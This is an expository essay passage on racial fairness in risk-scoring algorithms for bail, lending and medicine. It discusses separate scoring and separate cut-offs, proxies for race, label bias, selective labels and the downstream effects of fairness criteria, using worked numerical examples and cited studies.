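Separate cut-offs openly give some people different recommendations because of race. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts that US courts would probably reject them but argues that separate scoring may not count as disparate treatment. This is the US legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. Purves and Davis also consider her argument as a moral claim, since the legal right against disparate treatment presumably protects a moral right.

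Hellman describes a score that uses race only to decide which other facts count. Unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, so the score would include it only for white defendants. In another of her examples, a social network looks for fake profiles. An unusual name is a warning sign among people of European descent, who mostly choose from a small stock of names, but many Native Americans have names that nobody else shares. A system that ignores this difference will flag real Native American users as fake. In one sense the separate rules treat everybody the same, because they judge each person only by facts that are informative about that person.

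Hellman argues that officials can classify people by race without disparate treatment, and she gives the US census as an example. The census asks people their race, and the answers influence electoral districts and public spending, but she suggests that the effects on any individual are too remote to count as disparate treatment. She argues that race in the algorithm likewise only determines which other facts matter, and those facts then produce the score.

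The second practice is the use of suspect descriptions. If a victim says that her attacker was a Black man, the police look for a Black man. They rely on a generalization about how trustworthy witnesses are, whereas police who stop Black men more often rely on a generalization about Black men. Hellman likens separate scoring to the use of suspect descriptions, because separate scoring relies on a generalization about what unstable housing indicates, given a person's race. She admits that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice, and that the case law may have no coherent rationale.

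Purves and Davis reject both comparisons. Against the first, they use their example of two defendants with identical records. Only the white defendant is rated high-risk, because his drug convictions add more points. He would not have received that rating if the court had classified him as Black. Nobody can trace a particular person's fortunes to a census answer in this way.

Purves and Davis distinguish between building the algorithm, when race is indeed only distantly connected to any defendant, and using it, when race determines which points he gets. They also imagine a system that assigns points by the same rule for everyone and then adjusts each total by race, producing exactly the same scores as the original algorithm. Race would then affect the scores directly. Since every defendant gets the same result either way, the order of the steps cannot make a moral difference.

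They object to the second comparison because the court wants to know about a particular defendant. To infer his risk from "unstable housing predicts reoffending among white people," the court needs the further claim that a white person with unstable housing reoffends with a certain probability. That claim is a generalization about members of a race, which the police don't need in order to act on a witness's description.

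I think the reply succeeds, because if two people who differ only in race get different scores, the difference must rest on some claim about how the races differ. Hellman's argument also faces a second problem, because a separate model normally has its own starting value, the points that everyone in the group gets before any other fact counts. Giving one race a higher starting value treats its members as riskier when everything else is zero, which is a racial generalization by her own definition. Her argument could therefore cover at most a system in which race changes the weights of other facts but adds no points itself. Someone who objects to any recommendation that depends on race has the same reason to reject separate scoring as to reject separate cut-offs.

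### Which rule would a defendant choose?

Purves and Davis still think the two designs differ morally. Their test is whether people would prefer the other group's rule. In their example, the cut-off for a high-risk rating is six for white defendants and eight for Black defendants. Every white defendant who would not reoffend would prefer the Black cut-off because, before anyone looks at his file, it gives him a smaller chance of being mistakenly rated high-risk.

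Separate scoring need not have this effect. In their example, unstable housing raises only white defendants' scores and a low level of education raises only Black defendants' scores. If each adds two points, the possible results are:

| Defendant | Points under the white rule | Points under the Black rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing, more education | 2 | 0 |
| Stable housing, little education | 0 | 2 |
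| Unstable housing, little education | 2 | 2 |
| Stable housing, more education | 0 | 0 |

Some white defendants would do better under the rule for Black defendants, and others would do worse. If separate rules are more accurate than a shared rule, they can lower the false positive rate in both groups. Defendants of either race who would not reoffend are then less likely, on average, to be wrongly classified as high risk, although some individuals are worse off.

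Some evidence suggests that race can help in this way. An abstract on The Living Library, a research digest, describes a comparison of three strategies for scoring 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision: omitting race, blinding the score to race's effects, and giving the algorithm access to race. All the scores predicted arrests for violent crime about equally well. Giving the algorithm access to race could produce the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates.

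The distinction holds only if the two rules cross, meaning that each is harsher than the other for some people and more lenient for others. The rules in Purves and Davis's own drug-conviction example do not cross. They differ only in the points they give for a drug conviction, so no white defendant would do worse under the Black rule, and those with a drug conviction would get a lower score. White defendants therefore have the same kind of complaint about these rules as they have about separate cut-offs.

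A different starting value can have the same result. If a lender takes ten points off every score in group B because its members default more often than their files suggest, everyone in B would prefer group A's formula. Supporters of a single cut-off allow race-aware scores of this kind.

Purves and Davis also assess separate cut-offs before anyone has seen a defendant's file, but use differences between files to explain why separate scoring does not disadvantage every white defendant. Before anyone sees the files, all white defendants who would not reoffend face the same risk of error under any given rule. They would all prefer the rule for Black defendants if it produced fewer false positives among white people. At that stage, the defence of separate scoring depends on each group having a lower false positive rate under its own rule than under the other group's, which is a version of the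 no-envy condition. More accurate rules may meet this condition, but a designer has to check that they do.

The case for separate cut-offs is also stronger than the preference test suggests. If the court used a cut-off of six for everyone and now raises it to eight for Black defendants only, white defendants are no worse off than before. Purves and Davis contrast this with affirmative action in hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss. A court can rate one defendant low-risk without rating another high-risk. They add that the change could help repair past injustice, but they leave open whether separate cut-offs are permissible.

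This defence fails if a court has a fixed number of jail places to fill, if a lender has limited capital, or if the designer moves both cut-offs, as Hardt and colleagues' method can. Even when no defendant is worse off, some of the additional people released may commit crimes that harm others.

### How other facts reveal race

A designer can easily delete race from the inputs, but the other inputs may still reveal it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system finds, in twenty years of records without racial data, that people from a certain postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank can treat racial groups differently without knowing anyone's race. An input may predict repayment for good reasons and also reliably indicate race, so its connection with race alone does not prove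 that the bank should drop it.

Language models can pick up much fainter hints of race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had five such models set interest rates on loans. It replaced any mention of race with the name of the borrower's university. Even when the models had only this name and a credit score, their rates differed widely between borrowers.

Race is hard to hide even from a human decision maker, as a California law shows. Since 2025, prosecutors there have had to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, built software that removes these details as well as locations, hairstyles and eye colour. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

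They then tested how well a statistical model could still guess race, using 1,445 reports from 36 states. A language model rated the racial clues in each report, and the statistical model combined the ratings. The figures below give the chance that the statistical model ranked a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county. A figure of 50% is no better than random guessing.

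| Information available | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82% |
| What remains under California's rule | 70% |
| What remains after the software's additional deletions | 63% |
| Only county demographics, alleged offences and basic features of the text | 53% |

California's rule removed only about two-fifths of the difference between a full report and the bare minimum. The software removed more, though these figures hold only if it deletes everything it should. In a separate check, 3.3% of reports still contained something the state requires offices to remove. The guesses also came from a model, and experienced prosecutors may guess better or worse.

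Prosecutors still have to see some clues to race. The alleged crime may correlate with race, and Walia and colleagues think a prosecutor should usually see a victim's exact words, even if the dialect suggests the victim's race. They also raise the possibility that where most defendants come from a disadvantaged group, prosecutors will assume that every defendant does, and so treat everyone equally but too harshly.

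A lender that wants to remove proxies for race first has to decide what counts as one. In Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a simple proxy is a single feature that reveals group membership, and a complex proxy is a set of features that does so together. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes a test for simple proxies. It divides a feature into its possible values or ranges and finds the one with the largest share of group members. The feature fails if

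largest share ≥ B × π / (1 − π + B × π)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender regards as too much. A B of 19, for example, means that the value is 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. The limit is then 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants, but only 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed limit of 95% would miss most proxies for the small group, because a value would have to be about 614 times as common among its members to reach it.

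The test uses the most revealing value because an average can obscure it. Suppose 2% of group B attended a college that nobody in group A attended. Knowing whether applicants attended that college tells the lender almost nothing about the race of most of them, so attendance correlates only weakly with race overall. But the lender can be certain that anyone who did attend belongs to group B.

Someone still has to choose the limit, B. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between racial groups, yet lenders agree that they may use them. He suggests using such accepted features as reference points for B. The test can apply the limit consistently, but the limit depends on a judgement about which racial differences are acceptable. The US Federal Reserve defines a proxy differently, as a feature that predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group. Under that definition, a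 feature could reveal race clearly and still be acceptable because it predicts repayment in its own right.

Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that no technical definition can settle which features count as proxies for race. Courts have treated some features linked to race, such as location and ancestry, as proxies but have declined to treat others, such as certain hairstyles, the same way. Programmers now make similar choices with little legal guidance, and Gamal thinks they rely on their own intuitions about race.

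The strictest solution would be to delete every feature that correlates with race. In data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that every input risk tools commonly use correlated with race, including the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. Deleting them all would leave the court with almost nothing to base its predictions on. A supporter of a race-blind rule therefore has to accept some proxies or find a way to use the features without the racial information in them.

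### Using race in training but not in use

A designer can use data on race to build a model and then withhold a person's race when the model scores them. Knowing race while building the model can help the designer remove its influence.

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 800 applicants live in the north of town and 200 in the south. In group B, 200 live in the north and 800 in the south. In both parts of town, 70% of applicants from A and 50% from B repay, so a person's address predicts nothing once we know their group. But a lender that leaves out race will find that 66% of northerners and 54% of southerners repay, and it will score southerners 12 percentage points lower only because address is a sign of race.

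Yang and Dobbie propose two ways to prevent this. The first includes race when estimating how much each other fact matters, so that those facts do not absorb the effect of race. The model then scores new people without using their race. In the example, the address would get no weight and everyone would score 60%. The second fits the model to white defendants only and applies it to everybody. A lender that did this with A's records would give everyone a score of 70%.

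In the New York data, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants the court would detain, compared with commonly used tools. Yang and Dobbie argue that the methods treat people equally because nobody's own race affects their score. But the scores are no longer calibrated within groups. In the lending example, the first method underestimates A's chance of repaying by ten points and overestimates B's by ten. The second method also assumes that a given fact predicts the same thing for both groups, which supporters of separate scoring deny.

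Gamal's deeper objection is that we cannot separate race from its proxies, because people have always used those proxies to decide who belongs to which race. In the 1920s, US judges had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and could become a citizen. The question put to them included his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that a method that removes "race" from such facts relies on a racial label that those facts helped to create. This is a good reason not to call the result free of race, but a lender can still remove the statistical association between such facts and the racial labels people use today.

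Sharma's remedy for proxies also uses race only in training. It takes the feature that reveals race and adds a correction calculated from the applicant's other features, so that no value of the corrected feature predicts membership in one group too strongly. In tests on artificial and public data, keeping the corrected feature gave better predictions than deleting the feature. However, the method corrects one feature at a time, and several acceptable features may still reveal race together.

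Other models are trained with a penalty for differences between groups, for example in approval rates, but cannot use race when they score a new applicant. If a seemingly harmless feature is more common in the disadvantaged group, such a model can narrow the gap by giving higher scores to applicants who have it. The model then favours applicants who resemble members of that group, whether or not they belong to it.

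The fictional lender's three bands show how this goes wrong. With its single cut-off, the lender approves 50% of A and 20% of B. Suppose that in each band 80% of A's applicants live in the north and 80% of B's in the south, and that address does not predict repayment within a band. The lender wants to narrow the gap without refusing anyone it now approves. If it cannot use race, its cheapest option is to approve southerners in the 60% band.

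| Rule | Additional loans in A | Additional loans in B | Gap in approval rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 80% | 0 | 0 | 30 points | $35,000 |
| Also approve southerners in the 60% band | 60 | 240 | 12 points | $5,000 |
| Separate cut-offs, with a lottery in B's 60% band | 0 | 180 | 12 points | $17,000 |

The second rule gives loans to 60 people in A because they live where most of B lives. The lender wanted to help B, but the rule refuses 60 people in B who have the same chance of repaying, because they live in the north, away from most of their group. Separate cut-offs narrow the gap by the same amount and cost $18,000 instead of $30,000, because every additional loan goes to someone in B.

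With more features, the model could predict race more accurately and would make fewer of these mistakes. If everyone in B lived in the south and everyone in A in the north, rewarding southerners would be the same as giving B a lower cut-off. The algorithm that Wilms and Heitz tested on census data came close to this. So a model of this kind either reproduces separate cut-offs or approximates them badly, and it becomes less blind to race as the approximation improves.

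Few people have a principled reason to prefer a rule that favours a racial group through proxies. Separate cut-offs are better for narrowing the gap, and they make the preference visible. A supporter of race neutrality has grounds to reject both. Culver (2025), in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, an article for the Pacific Legal Foundation, calls the use of postcode and income as substitutes for racial preferences "discrimination by proxy". A lender that rewards a southern address to approve more people from group B is open to the same charge, even though it never asks anyone's race.

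## When records are biased and rules have later effects

Designers fit every rule described so far to records of what happened to earlier applicants, patients or defendants. The statistical arguments about those rules depend on the same records, because accuracy, true positive rates and calibration all measure a rule against recorded outcomes. Hardt and colleagues warn that these outcomes may be unreliable or biased, and that choosing a good outcome measure takes knowledge of the field. Demographic parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, because anyone can check it from the decisions and each person's group.

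### When the record differs from what matters

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters, in ways that vary by group. Courts want to predict crimes, for example, but their records usually show only arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, they may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same crime. A model fitted to arrests would then underestimate the risk that white defendants pose.

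Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 400 in each group commit another crime. The police catch half the offenders in A and three-quarters of those in B, so the records show that 20% of A and 30% of B reoffended. If nothing else in the records helps with prediction, a race-blind model assigns everyone a 25% risk, while separate models for each group assign 20% to everyone in A and 30% to everyone in B. A court that uses the separate models and detains anyone with a risk above 28% would detain everyone in B and nobody in A, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

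Error rates have the same problem. The 800 people in A with no new arrest include 200 offenders whom the police missed, while the 700 in B include only 100. A court that equalised false positive rates would count all 300 missed offenders as law-abiding.

The bias is probably smaller for serious crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is consistent with reports from victims and people's accounts of their own offending. This supports their focus on violent crime in the Broward County study. Chouldechova's base rates count all crimes, so uneven policing may have affected them more.

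A hospital has a similar problem if it wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients but selects them by predicted medical costs. Suppose patients with four chronic illnesses cost $10,000 a year in group A and $6,000 in group B, because people in B have more trouble getting treatment. If half of these patients belong to each group, a race-blind model predicts $8,000 for all of them. Separate models predict $10,000 for those in A and $6,000 for those in B. With a cut-off of $7,000, the race-blind model offers extra care to everyone with four illnesses, while the separate models offer it only to those in A.

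In both examples, using race makes it possible to predict the recorded outcome more accurately but leads to less equal treatment of people who are equally dangerous or equally ill. Testing the models on new records would not expose the problem, because the new records have the same bias. The separate models would even pass the checks for harm that Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend, since each group's own model best predicts that group's recorded outcomes.

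Using race can have the opposite effect when the bias is in the inputs. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 200 frequent offenders with a 60% chance of reoffending, and that everyone else has a 10% chance. The police have previously arrested all the frequent offenders in both groups and 200 other people in B. A previous arrest then indicates a 60% risk in A and a 35% risk in B. A race-blind model assigns a 43% risk to everyone with an arrest, so a court with a 40% cut-off detains 400 people in B, half of whom are low-risk. With a race-aware score, the court detains nobody in B. It therefore also releases B's frequent offenders, because it cannot distinguish them from the low-risk people by their arrest records.

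Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that in theory, a score that includes race is robust to inputs that predict less well for one group. They add that designers often drop such inputs instead, which may leave too little information to recognise the low-risk people in a group.

The correction works only if the new outcome data are reliable. If the patrols that produced the extra arrests in B continue, they will also produce extra rearrests. A previous arrest will then seem to predict crime in B better than it does, and a model fitted to B's records will rate the low-risk people as high-risk.

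### Two explanations for the same statistics

Even with reliable outcomes, the same statistics can have very different explanations. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary scenarios.

In the profiling scenario, a lender knows two things about each applicant. The first, such as the language the applicant speaks at home, reveals race but doesn't otherwise help predict repayment. The second is a financial record, which is related to race only because the groups repay at different rates. The most accurate score combines the two, so applicants with identical financial records get different scores because of race.

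In the wealth scenario, an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not use race.

Hardt and colleagues choose numbers that make the two scores statistically identical. They code one group as 1 and the other as −1. In the profiling scenario, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second repay. The financial record is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, plus random noise, and the best score is

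score = financial record + group code

Someone with this score has the following chance of repaying:

chance of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × score))

Two applicants with a financial record of 0 therefore score 1 and −1, and their chances of repaying are 88% and 12% respectively. In the wealth scenario, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution within each group as this score, and the same relation to repayment. An applicant who scores 1 still has an 88% chance of repaying, but now because she is rich.

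No test that uses only scores, outcomes and race can tell the scenarios apart. In both, the score is calibrated within groups but fails equalized odds, and subtracting the group code from the score corrects the failure. This removes race from the score in the profiling scenario but adds it in the wealth scenario, to compensate for the difference in wealth. Seeing the applicants' features doesn't help unless the lender knows what they mean, because wealth could equal the sum of the other two features.

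Someone who wants a race-blind rule would reject the profiling score and accept the wealth score, but she cannot tell from error rates or calibration which one a lender is using. Supporters of a single cut-off can accept both scores, and supporters of equalized odds would correct both. Both groups disagree with her about whether the cause of a racial difference should matter.

### A calibrated score that spares one group

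A dishonest designer can also exploit the limits of such tests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing to treat everyone alike. The official detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%, regardless of race. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend.

For Black defendants, the official uses information such as prior arrests to sort people into risk bands of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores this information and gives everyone a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, because 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend in either group. But no white defendant reaches the cut-off for detention. If 400 of 1,000 Black defendants are in the 10% band, 400 in the 20% band and 200 in the 40% band, the court detains 200 of them, including 120 who would not have reoffended.

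In redlining, by contrast, US lenders judged applicants mainly by their neighbourhood and ignored facts that would have identified creditworthy people in minority areas. In both cases, the decision maker discriminates by choosing how much to know about each group. Separate scoring makes this easy, because the designer can use different features for each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that any organisation has done this to risk scores on purpose, but carelessness can have similar effects. COMPAS scores, for instance, are calibrated for reoffending of any kind. Of the defendants who scored seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. The researchers still predicted violent crime better than COMPAS did by using a standard statistical model. They conclude that an auditor has to inspect the algorithm itself.

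### Outcomes that nobody observes

Courts and lenders learn outcomes only for the people they release or approve, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The fictional lender has this problem because it lends only to the top band and never learns that 330 people it refused in group B would have repaid. Without that number, it cannot calculate B's true positive rate, so it cannot tell whether it meets the equal opportunity criterion.

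Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, address the problem by using New York City's system for assigning judges to bail cases. Assignment is effectively random among cases from the same court and period, so each judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release many more people than others. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for all defendants. No judge does this, so the researchers extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. For example, if 24% of the people released by a judge with a 70% release rate misbehaved, and the figures were 28% at 80% and 32% at 90%, the estimate for all defendants would be about 36%.

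The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, and that judges affect misconduct (missing court or being rearrested) only by deciding whom to release. The researchers applied it to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013, and estimated that 35% of white and 44% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

They then fitted a model to the released defendants, leaving out race, and had it recommend releasing 73% of all defendants, the city's actual rate. To measure discrimination, they compared white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released:

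discrimination = (1 − m) × (gap in release rates among people who would behave) + m × (gap among people who would misbehave)

where m is the share of all defendants who would misbehave. The result was 7.9 percentage points in favour of white defendants. The overall gap in recommended release rates was 10.4 points, so differences in actual misconduct explained only about a quarter of it.

Most of the discrimination was among people who would misbehave. Within this group, the model recommended releasing an estimated 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would behave, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Arnold and colleagues therefore warn that the equal opportunity criterion, which here compares only people who would behave, may miss discrimination that a broader measure detects.

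Selective labels had little effect on the measurement. Using only released defendants lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect on prediction was larger, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, using the same New York records. This time they used a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, as many bail tools do. A conventional version gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points (about 8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

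The gap came from the inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction, for instance, than white defendants who would behave the same way. For a linear model,

gap in scores = the sum, over all inputs, of (the input's weight × the racial gap in that input among people with the same misconduct potential)

The researchers removed the gap by subtracting each input's racial difference from every Black defendant's record before fitting the model. They also used the judges to correct for the missing outcomes. The new model had no gap in scores, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The improvement came from correcting for missing outcomes, and removing the racial gap reduced it very little.

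The new model uses each defendant's race. Because the model is linear, adjusting for race lowers every Black defendant's score by the same number of points, which has the same effect as a more lenient cut-off for Black defendants. Supporters of race-blind rules would therefore object to it. Label bias may also remain because misconduct includes rearrest, although the researchers got similar results when they predicted only missed court dates.

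Liu and colleagues show how a lender or court can test an existing rule without randomly assigned judges. They make the assumption that favours the rule most, which is that every unobserved outcome would have matched the rule's decision. Suppose a rule approves a certain kind of applicant. Of the last 100 such people, 60 got loans and 55 of those 60 defaulted. Even if the other 40 would all have repaid, refusing all 100 would have caused fewer errors (45) than approving them all (55).

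Changes like this make up the improved rule that Liu and colleagues construct, which does not take group membership as an input.

This test measures fairness by demographic parity, which can be calculated without knowing outcomes. True positive rates would be harder to use, since nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier for other measures if they assume that people with the same recorded facts behave alike whether or not a court releases them. That assumption fails if judges respond to something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply either method to real records.

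### A reason to predict better

A rule can also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria give lenders a reason to improve their models. Poor predictions about a small group become expensive when the lender must approve the same share of people who would repay in every group. Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive, because the group with the worst predictions limits the lender's accuracy for everyone, however small that group is.

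To see how large the effect can be, suppose, as in the case for separate models, that better data would let the fictional lender find 150 people in B's bottom band who have a 90% chance of repaying.

| Requirement | Profit with current data | Profit with better data | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35,000 | $42,500 | $7,500 |
| Equal true positive rates, by the cheapest method | $23,500 | $41,200 | $17,600 |
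| Equal true positive rates, without lowering A's rate | $9,600 | $39,600 | $30,000 |

The requirement more than doubles what the lender would pay for better data, and forbidding the lender to level down further increases its incentive to get that data. The lender's figures are rounded.

However, the lender may only be able to get these data by lending to people it currently refuses. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) studies employers in this position, who fit a separate model to each group. If they have few records on a minority, they may underestimate its members by chance. If they then stop hiring from it, they never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper finds that temporary affirmative action improves efficiency and equality. This suggests that a lender may do better by approving more people in B for a while than by refining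 a model based on the same few records.

### A reason to become qualified

Applicants also respond to rules. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) describes how an employer's low expectations of a group can come true. Members of the group see little point in training, so fewer of them become qualified, which confirms the employer's belief. Each decision fits the data, and a fairness check on one decision at a time will often miss the cycle.

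Zhu (2024), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, studies this cycle using a model that the economists Coate and Loury published in 1993. Two groups start out alike, and each person can pay a cost to become qualified. The decision maker sees only imperfect evidence of who has done so. The reward for becoming qualified is

reward = value of acceptance × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

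Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000. If the decision maker accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in group A, becoming qualified raises a person's expected payoff by $6,000. If the decision maker expects fewer people in group B to be qualified and demands stronger evidence from them, it might accept only 40% of the qualified and 5% of the unqualified, which reduces the gain to $3,500. Fewer people in B will then find it worthwhile to become qualified.

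Demographic parity does not reliably end the cycle. The decision maker can meet the requirement by accepting people in group B on weaker evidence, which gives people in that group less reason to become qualified. If the requirement ends, the original discrimination can return.

Zhu finds that equal opportunity does better, provided the decision maker's estimates are correct. In the model, evidence of qualification means the same thing in both groups, so equal true positive rates require the same standard of evidence. The false positive rates then match too, and both groups have the same reason to become qualified. Every stable outcome under the rule is fair. The decision maker would therefore need separate cut-offs on the estimated probability only until the groups' base rates converged, which is a better defence of separate cut-offs than Hardt and colleagues give.

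If the estimates are biased, however, unfair outcomes can persist. A regulator calculates each group's true positive rate from the decision maker's own estimates of who is qualified, so the calculated rates may be equal even when the actual rates are not. Label bias could cause this kind of error.

Zhu therefore proposes another rule, called common identity. The decision maker estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified as if they belonged to each race in turn, averages the estimates using fixed weights, and applies a single cut-off to the average. If a file indicates a 90% chance for someone in A and 50% for someone in B, then with equal weights everyone with that file gets 70%. The rule treats people with the same file alike, and in the model it still leads to fair outcomes when the estimates are biased.

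Like Yang and Dobbie's methods, it uses race to build the score but not to distinguish between applicants. Zhu also proves that removing race from the training data can make fair and unfair situations look identical, so no rule based on those data can be relied on to end the discrimination.

These results depend on the strong assumption that each input either reflects only whether a person is qualified or is merely a proxy for race. Wealth in Hardt and colleagues' second scenario is neither, because it affects repayment and differs between groups even among people who repay. Zhu suggests that regulators could require decision makers to remove such inputs, but a lender that could not consider wealth would predict repayment much less accurately. The results also require that becoming qualified be equally hard for each group, which is unlikely where one group has worse schools or less savings.

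### What a loan does to the borrower

A more generous lending cut-off can hurt the group it is meant to help, because a default makes later borrowing harder. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and others, 2018) models how lending decisions change a group's later credit scores. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) cites it as showing that fairness criteria can have harmful long-term effects.

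Suppose that repaying a loan from the fictional lender raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying raises their score by 30 points on average (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 150). A loan to someone with a 60% chance lowers it by 30 on average. With a single cut-off at 80%, the average score across all 1,000 people in B rises by 6 points. If the lender approves another 254 people in B to equalise true positive rates, the average falls by 1.6 points instead, which may make it harder for the group to borrow later.

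The result depends on how much a default lowers the borrower's credit score. If it lowered the score by only 50 points, the additional loans would increase the average gain in B from 8 points to about 10.5. Lending also has later effects beyond credit scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who generally favour a single cut-off, suggest that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth and help repair past underinvestment. Their proof that a single cut-off is best covers only immediate effects, so it does not rule out these later benefits.

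### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Most people can apply to more than one lender, so Gradwohl and colleagues ask what share of each group's repayers get at least one offer. They find that this share can differ between groups even if every lender meets the equal opportunity criterion.

In one of their examples, two lenders use separate models for each group. Each lender has enough data to build its own model for group A but not for group B, so both buy the same group B model from another company. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 20% of applicants who would repay. In group A, the lenders make their mistakes independently, so both refuse only 4% of these applicants, and the other 96% get at least one offer. In group B, both lenders refuse the same people, so only 80% get an offer.

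For two lenders that each meet the criterion, the gap is

gap in offers = s₁ × s₂ × |r_A − r_B|

where r is the correlation between the lenders' decisions about repayers in a group, and s is √(w × (1 − w)) for a lender that wrongly refuses a share w of repayers. With w at 0.2 and correlations of 0 and 1, the gap is 16 points. It shrinks as the models improve. Lenders are most likely to share a model for a group on which they have few records, so the group that stands to gain from a separate model may also face this problem.

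Making each lender fairer can widen the gap between groups across the market. For example, two lenders might each wrongly refuse 10% of repayers in one group and 20% in another. They refuse the same repayers in the first group, but in the second, only half of the repayers refused by one lender are also refused by the other. As a result, 90% of repayers in each group get at least one offer. Each lender then cuts its wrongful refusals in the second group to 10% by approving half of the applicants it had refused, chosen at random. If the lenders choose independently, the share of repayers with an offer rises to 97.5% in the second group and stays at 90% in the first. The market as a whole no longer satisfies equal opportunity, although nobody has lost an offer.

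The change can also do harm. Suppose one lender serves everybody, and a second, which never makes mistakes, serves only group B. If the first lender refuses some people in B who would repay, they can go to the second. If the first lender then equalises its rates by also refusing people in A who would repay, those in A have nowhere else to go.

Gradwohl and colleagues used about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, to test how often fairness adjustments backfire. The data did not include race, so they grouped borrowers by whether they had a mortgage. When two lenders competed for the same borrowers and each trained its model on 100,000 loans, adjusting both models widened the gap between groups across the market in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the models differed. When each trained on only 300 loans, the gap widened in more than three-quarters of runs, but the gaps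 could be tiny. In one run, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments show that a regulator cannot assume a market is fair because each lender in it is fair, but they provide little evidence of how large racial gaps would be.

### What judges do with recommendations

In many courts and hospitals, a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues that the fairness of the result therefore also depends on that person's beliefs, incentives and existing biases.

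Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require low- and moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

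Albright compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% for those just below the high-risk cut-off. Some of the increase may have come from the policy's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, though Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased decisions not to set money bail by 30% to 40% near the cut-off.

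Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to identify these defendants as low-risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised release.

These estimates combine defendants of all races, so they don't show whether judges follow lenient recommendations equally often for Black and white defendants. A difference could undo the intended effect of a carefully chosen rule. For example, if a recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions from 40% to 60% for white defendants but only from 40% to 50% for Black defendants with the same risk, it would create a ten-point gap. Albright cites research suggesting that decision makers may respond to algorithms differently depending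 on a person's age or socioeconomic status. Arnold and colleagues report that studies of algorithms in use have found mixed effects on racial disparities.

The Kentucky evidence suggests that changing only the recommendation, as separate cut-offs do, can change what happens to defendants. But the Kentucky recommendations used the same cut-off for everyone. A judge who knows that the court applies a more lenient cut-off to Black defendants may give the recommendations less weight, and a judge who can see the underlying score can apply the same cut-off to everyone anyway.

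## What medicine has learned from race-adjusted formulas

Hospitals added race to many formulas and have recently been removing it, so medicine offers evidence of what happens in both cases. A March 2025 count, cited in The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), found 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation that still took race or ethnicity into account. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from such tools.

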